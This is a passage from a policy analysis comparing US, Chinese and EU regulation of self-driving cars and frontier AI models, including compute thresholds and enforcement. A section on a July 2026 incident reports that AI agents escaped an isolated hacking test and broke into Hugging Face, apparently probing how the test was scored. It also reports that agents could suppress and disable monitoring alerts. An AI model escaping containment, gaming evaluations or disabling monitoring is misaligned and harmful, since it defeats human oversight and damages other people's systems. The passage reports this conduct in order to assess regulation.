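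NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for the incomplete reports. It also ordered the company to report regularly on its mileage in each zip code, its software updates, its traffic violations and its own safety benchmarks. This was good post-market surveillance, but it came too late. General Motors gave up on robotaxis that December, when only the first mileage report had come due.

It is unclear whether the suspension was a false alarm. NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians and found five collisions, three with injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). These findings don't prove that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. But a regulator that depends on companies' own crash reports has to punish misleading ones severely, so the DMV's second reason would have justified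 a suspension even if the cars had been fairly safe.

### The Xiaomi crash in Anhui

China tightened its rules for driver assistance in February 2025, a month before its best-known crash involving the technology. The industry ministry and the market regulator told carmakers to submit technical data on these systems, report crashes quickly and stop using software updates to hide defects. The law firm CMS notes in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* that the notice set no penalties of its own, so older fines, most of them modest, applied.

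On the night of March 29 a Xiaomi SU7 that had been driving with driver assistance on hit a concrete barrier on a highway in Anhui province and caught fire, killing three people. Caixin Global (2025) describes the system as engaged at impact, while Asianet Newsable reports that it had disengaged one second earlier. If safety statistics counted only crashes in which the system was on at impact, a company could improve its record by having the software hand over control just before a crash. NHTSA prevents this by counting any crash in which the system was on during the previous 30 seconds.

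Carmakers had encouraged drivers to trust these systems too much. That April, a Chinese newspaper collected slogans, including promises that people could hold meetings while driving or answer email on the way to work. On April 16, 18 days after the crash, the industry ministry met nearly 60 people from major carmakers and the Equipment Industry Development Center, which explained the admission rules. The ministry told the carmakers to test fully, explain the limits of their systems and avoid exaggerated advertising, according to SMM's *MIIT* (2025). *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features* (Xiao, 2025) describes this as a ban, though the ministry was mostly pressing companies to follow the February notice.

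In August the ministry and the market regulator published a draft notice that would bar companies from implying that assisted driving is autonomous driving (IT Home, *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other departments*, 2025). Draft mandatory safety standards followed on September 17. Two days later Xiaomi recalled 116,887 cars because the software could fail to recognize or warn of certain extreme situations. Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* gives August 30 as the last production date, so Xiaomi kept building cars with the fault for five months after the crash.

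| Days after the crash | Cruise, 2023 | Xiaomi, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First official step | 14 (federal investigation) | 18 (ministry meeting) |
| First order or recall | 22 (permits suspended) | 174 (recall) |
| Vehicles covered | 950 | 116,887 |

The table compares different products, which makes the United States look much faster. California could stop Cruise at once because the company needed a permit and ran every car itself. No American agency had similar leverage over driver assistance in cars that people already owned. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. China was faster on driver assistance, taking less than six months from the crash, while the Tesla recall took 28 months even counting only from the start of the investigation.

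China also suspended permission for robotaxis for several months, until July 2026, after about 100 of Baidu's cars went out of control in Wuhan (San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). The freeze also affected companies that had no part in the failure. Momenta, a competitor, received a license to test in Shenzhen only when the freeze ended (Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*). In California, by contrast, Waymo kept driving while its rival Cruise was suspended. A general freeze makes sense if all systems might share the fault, but officials could have lifted it for each company once it showed that its cars were unaffected.

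### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

The EU's most recent important decision came on April 10, 2026, when RDW approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Despite its name, it is a driver-assistance system. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road, and the car monitors their eyes.

RDW had tested the system for more than 18 months. Its staff made over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads and checked Tesla's data from 1.8 million kilometers (1.1 million miles) of European driving, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. That is far more scrutiny than any American or Chinese authority is known to have given a driver-assistance system before sale. RDW would still probably have missed a fault as rare as Cruise's, because a fault that occurs every 10 million miles has an 89% chance of not appearing in that much driving.

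The Dutch approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software is provisional and at first applied only in the Netherlands. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that the approval opened an EU procedure for new technologies. Other countries may accept the Dutch decision for their own roads while all 27 member states consider whether to make it valid across the EU. If they refuse, the provisional approval ends six months later. By late November, nearly a dozen countries had followed the Dutch, the most populous being Italy, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. Two meetings passed without a vote, and the third was postponed from December 1 to December 15. Germany's transport minister supports approval, according to Stan's *Germany backs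 EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (2026).

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected within a week. Its *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argues that the system appears to go beyond even the planned expansion of the United Nations rules on driver assistance, especially by starting maneuvers on its own. In June Reuters reported that Tesla had given regulators safety figures that independent researchers called misleading, and the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW replied that it had validated the data and taken its own measurements, but outsiders can't check this because Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed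 asleep*).

The approval originally let the software exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, so it could drive at 150 kilometers an hour where the limit was 100. In November RDW accepted Tesla's request to reduce this margin to 10%, which lowered that maximum to 110 (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The quick correction is a good sign for the provisional procedure, but it is strange that 18 months of tests ended with approval of the higher figure.

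RDW also requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and it can investigate or impose measures based on the reports. The Dutch approval is therefore one of the few decisions on an AI product in the three jurisdictions that combine proof before sale, provisional permission and regular new data.

### What the safety figures can show

Judging a crash rate requires a count of crashes, the distance driven and a fair comparison with other drivers. No jurisdiction requires companies to publish all three. Most of the figures below come from the companies. The American and Chinese figures are from 2024 and 2025, and both fleets have grown since then.

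| System | Fleet | Distance | Reported result | Who measured it, against what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US, driverless | About 3,000 (December 2025) | 127 million miles, or 204 million km (September 2025) | About 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries | Waymo, against human drivers in the same cities |
| Baidu's Apollo Go, mostly in China, driverless | More than 1,000 (2025) | 140 million km (late 2025) | One-fourteenth as many insurance claims (2024) | Baidu, from insurance data, against human drivers |
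| Tesla, Netherlands, supervised | Nearly 40,000 (June 2026) | 24 million km | No "relevant incidents" | RDW, with no baseline |
| Tesla, Europe, supervised | Not given | 100 million km (September 2026) | Considerably fewer collisions | Tesla, against Teslas that people drove themselves |

Waymo's evidence is the strongest. Its researchers adjust the figures for human drivers to match the kinds of road its cars use, and NHTSA publishes individual crash reports, so outsiders can check the count. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Waymo chooses where its cars drive, its staff took part in both analyses, and deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison. Still, a company would find it hard to hide many injuries from both a federal crash register and insurers.

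The register doesn't include mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. Another American company could report its crashes but not its mileage, and nobody could then calculate its crash rate. The public record would be much more useful if NHTSA required every company to file the mileage reports it ordered from Cruise.

China collects better information on driver assistance, at least on paper. Since 2025 carmakers have had to report every quarter how far their cars drove with the system on, and how often it shut itself off after a failure or reached the limits of its design. Officials could calculate a rate for each company, but they don't publish the data, and China has no public crash register like NHTSA's. Baidu, which runs China's largest robotaxi service, has a new model that can generate up to 100,000 kilometers of simulated driving a day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinas Baidu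 launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Simulated distance can help to find faults, but it should be counted separately from distance on real roads.

The European results show little about safety so far. Roughly five people die for every billion kilometers driven on Dutch roads. At that rate, ordinary drivers would have an 89% chance of covering 24 million kilometers without a death, so a record without deaths over that distance would be unsurprising. RDW doesn't explain which incidents count as "relevant". As of December, it had reported none that required it to intervene (NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026)).

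Tesla's own comparison, reported in PITANE.BLUE's *Na 100 miljoen kilometer* (2026), may favor the system because drivers decide when to use it. If they switch it off in heavy rain or a confusing city center, the hardest driving is counted as human driving. The comparison also measures the car and an attentive driver together. RDW used newer Teslas without the system as its baseline for approval, which removes the advantage of modern brakes and airbags, but it hasn't published the results. There are no comparable EU-wide figures for driverless cars.

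### What the delay may have cost

From November 2022, Tesla offered the supervised system to every American buyer who paid for it, almost three and a half years before the Dutch approval. American patients once waited about as long for heart devices already on sale in Europe. Europe's delay in approving the Tesla system would have led to avoidable deaths only if the system makes driving safer, which the published evidence can't establish. RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable, so Europeans may have received a better product by waiting. In September, a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after videos showed 43 drivers asleep at the wheel.

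The case that Europe lost something is stronger for robotaxis, because Waymo's results are good. But small fleets can save only a few lives. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each replace 80,000 kilometers of human driving a year. At the Dutch death rate, human drivers would cause 0.4 deaths a year over that distance, so even perfect robotaxis would save about one life every two and a half years. Morgan Stanley thinks China could have a million robotaxis by 2035. On the same assumptions, that fleet could save up to 400 lives a year, and a year's delay would be a serious loss.

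A small fleet is valuable mainly for the evidence it produces. Robotaxis would need to cover about 600 million kilometers without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill fewer people than Dutch drivers do. A company adding 1,500 cars a year, the EU's original limit for one type, would pass that distance during the third year. Such a limit works like the adjustable speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. Few people would die because of it in those three years if officials published the crashes and the distance driven, then raised the limit when the results were good.

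## General-purpose AI models: whether the rules kept up

Limits on general-purpose AI models go out of date much faster than a limit of 1,500 cars a year, because the same money and computing power produce a more capable model each year. These models are therefore the hardest test of whether governments can adjust their rules as a technology changes.

Three estimates from 2026 indicate how fast AI was advancing. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used internal data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*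 to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that the error the company's base models make when predicting unseen code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

METR had to rely on data that the companies supplied, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so regulators who read only the public version know less than the company does. Prices are also falling, so an ability that only a few companies could afford when officials drafted a rule may be affordable to everyone when the rule takes effect. At Epoch's rate, the price of a given ability falls by more than half in four months, the time China's quickest AI rule took, and to a thirteenth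 in the 12 months that the EU needed to move its timetable.

### What each system requires of the most capable models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Every provider must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", those whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce severe risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

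Most of the companies concerned have signed the code of practice of July 2025, though Meta refused that year. The code's safety chapter names four severe risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. Each signatory decides in advance which safeguards it would need at each level of dangerous ability, and reports to the Commission's AI Office before releasing a model. This suits a fast-changing technology better than the Annex III list of uses because the company has to assess what the model can do, but it also lets the company choose the level at which it would have to act.

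The Commission couldn't enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can now demand information and access to models, order providers to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A further regulation, in force since August 10, covers how officials gain access to models and appoint independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office may be too small to use these powers often. The Next Web put the responsible unit at 36 people in July, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 by 2030.

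The closest American equivalent is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it a summary of the risks from models they use only internally. No official has to approve the plan, so the law works mainly through disclosure.

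New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027. Legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law but kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Congress could still pre-empt both laws. A coalition of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose pre-emption, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

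The US federal government tests models only when their developers agree. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and directed it towards national security. The center has no power to block a release, and Congress has added no duties for the most capable models.

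China's binding rules barely address severe risks. None of the 31 risks in the test for filing specifically concerns hacking or weapons. The 2024 testing document tells providers to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons, but it includes no tests for these risks. The standards committee that issued it also publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists misuse for weapons and loss of human control among its concerns. The framework is only guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. This gap will matter more as Chinese models improve. Prabhakar and colleagues report assessments from mid-2026 that placed the best Chinese models only three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones.

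| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | More than 10^25 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations, with most duties for large companies | Public service with the capacity to influence opinion |
| Before release | Assess and reduce severe risks | Publish a safety plan and a report on the model | Pass a security assessment, mostly about content |
| Models in internal use | Disputed | Assess catastrophic risks and send summaries to the state | Exempt from the generative AI measures |
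| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Depends on which older law applies |

### Why a compute threshold ages

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, was a sensible first choice for a trigger. Developers know the figure in advance, and officials can apply the trigger without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends such thresholds as an indirect but objective measure that lets governments step in early. An adjustable speed limit like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend also needs a quantity to limit, and compute is easier to measure than capability.

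Over time, however, a fixed threshold goes wrong in two opposite ways. First, it catches too many models. When legislators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, only a handful of models could have exceeded it. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass it within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Many of these will be far from the best available, but the AI Office must supervise them all with the same small staff.

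A fixed threshold also misses capable models, because developers learn to do more with less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later, less than a twentieth of the threshold. It would be as capable as the models legislators had in mind, yet the Act's presumption of systemic risk wouldn't apply to it. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of ordinary models that officials supervise but exempt more of the capable models trained with less computation, so it is hard to say which way the threshold should move.

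Developers can also improve a model after training by having it do more computation for each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on this later computation. It also cites research on other ways to reach top performance while staying below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

Compute thresholds can also miss specialized models. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still classify it as a systemic risk, because the Act lets the Commission designate models for their capabilities or impact. President Biden's 2023 executive order handled this better in principle, by setting a separate threshold of 10^23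 for models trained mainly on biological data.

The figures come from the developers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no government has an independent technical way to check them.

### Who can change the threshold, and who has

| Rule | Who can change the trigger | Record |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Unchanged as of September 2026 |
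| US executive order of 2023, 10^26 | The Commerce Department | President Trump revoked the order after 15 months |
| California, 10^26 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Unchanged since it took effect in January 2026 |
| China, influence on public opinion | The CAC and the ministries that sign its rules | Unchanged since August 2023 |

On paper, the EU has the best arrangement. Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. The Commission can do this without a new law.

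The Commission has nevertheless moved slowly. In July 2025 it was planning to brief national governments that September on updating the threshold (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). In February 2026 an internal note listed the threshold review among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and in September the old threshold was still in force.

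That is at least 14 months from the first plans, longer than the EU took to pass the Digital Omnibus through two legislative bodies, so the procedure can't have caused the delay. Governments and experts agreed that the threshold was outdated, but they had different reasons for changing it. France and Germany wanted to raise it to relieve their own companies, but a higher threshold would also exempt models whose risks nobody has measured well. The Omnibus took effect six days before a deadline, whereas nothing forces the Commission to decide on the threshold.

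The president removed the American federal compute threshold before it could become outdated. The Commerce Department could have updated it regularly but never did. China has no compute threshold, though *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mentions one in a draft Chinese AI law. China revises its guidance quickly, and issued a second version of its safety framework in September 2025, a year after the first. But the framework is not binding, so companies can ignore both versions.

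### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to California's later complaint, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days. They gained access to five customer datasets.

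Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported an intrusion that the company had detected earlier that week. Hugging Face told law enforcement but didn't know whose AI agents were responsible. OpenAI announced on July 21 that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

On August 26, OpenAI and two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings on the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The outside investigation was useful because it changed the explanation of the agents' behavior. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were trying to get the test answers, but METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. No law required OpenAI to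 allow an outside investigation.

| | First official step | First formal demand | Order, fine or lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Talks with the company, public by July 31 | Requests for information, from August 24 | None |
| California | Investigation, September | Subpoena, September 30 | Lawsuit, November 16 |
| US Congress | Proposals for a shutdown requirement, July | None | None |
| China | None known | None known | None known |

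The EU responded fastest. Fifteen days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and two days before the Commission's new powers began, it was already in talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under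 human direction'*). On October 9 the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on loss of control.

In the United States, members of Congress proposed requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, as Tech Policy Press reported in July, but Congress has not passed such a requirement. China had less reason to act, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models there. China's state news agency covered the California lawsuit without quoting any Chinese official.

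Detection was quick mainly because the victim was a technology company that monitored its own systems. Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, a subpoena revealed about three times as many cases as OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily.

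### Rules for released models, trouble in the laboratory

The incident exposed a gap in the AI Act. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin think the July tests therefore fall outside it. According to The Next Web, the systemic-risk duties apply once a provider places a model on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released.

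The Commission takes a broader view. On September 11 its spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, recall models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a recall can't do much about a model that hasn't been released to customers. The Commission's better argument is that a company must manage severe risks throughout a model's life, beginning with its training. This argument would cover tests of any model on its way to market, but it is weaker for a model that stays in the laboratory. Only the EU's courts can settle the question, which could take years.

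China's 2023 measures exempt the same activity, since they cover only services open to the public. California's frontier law does cover models used internally, but its definition of a critical incident depends mostly on death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody may fall outside it. This may explain why the state sued under older laws.

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case on November 16, 123 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, which would violate the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a claim states have also used against polluters. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified,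 and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Each of the two defendants faces a penalty of at most $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count far more violations, for instance one for every customer it finds OpenAI misled. The orders the state wants matter more, because a judge could require specific safeguards for OpenAI's tests. Such an order would be a binding safety rule for developing a leading AI model, but it would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would have to learn the subject from the two sides' experts.

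### The case for precaution, and what it would restrict

The argument for acting early is strongest here. Waiting for harm and then correcting the rule works when the damage is limited and reversible, as it largely was at Hugging Face, but not when someone starts a pandemic with a model's help or people can no longer shut a system down. No company could pay for such damage. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Boone also reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If that ability grows, later incidents could be harder to notice as well as more harmful.

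Some developers agree, at least in part. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down. He asked for outside evaluators and an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Anthropic is one of the companies under investigation and has a commercial interest in how its rivals are regulated, so his support is weaker evidence than an independent expert's.

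Opponents of early rules reply that legislators can't know which features of a new technology will matter, and the record so far supports them. According to the European Parliament, the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Council and Parliament had to add one. That chapter relied on training compute just before developers found other ways to make models more capable. It also tied the main duties to a model's release, but the trouble in July 2026 came when the agents broke out of an evaluation meant to measure how dangerous they were. A strict rule could have made things worse, because a law that made such evaluations slow or legally risky would leave companies and governments knowing less about their models.

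This objection is strong against permanent rules built around one technical feature, but weaker against early action in general. For example, a government could require an independent check that a test environment is isolated before a company uses it to test a model's hacking ability. That rule would not depend on compute, release dates or a forecast of what the model can do, and it would delay a test by days or weeks without forbidding it. It would still need inspectors who understand these systems, and governments have had trouble hiring them.

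A rule that says when a model is too dangerous to train or release is harder to write. Levy and Perl would have regulators set an acceptable probability of failure and measure each system against it, as in aviation, where critical aircraft functions may fail no more than once in a billion operating hours. But their method covers a system's own errors within a defined range of inputs and excludes malicious attacks. An agent with internet access has no such range. Until someone develops a better measure, regulators will have to use rough ones such as compute and replace them when they stop working.

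By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. The legislature can ignore the advice, as US agencies have often ignored reviews they had promised, but it will have to do so in public.
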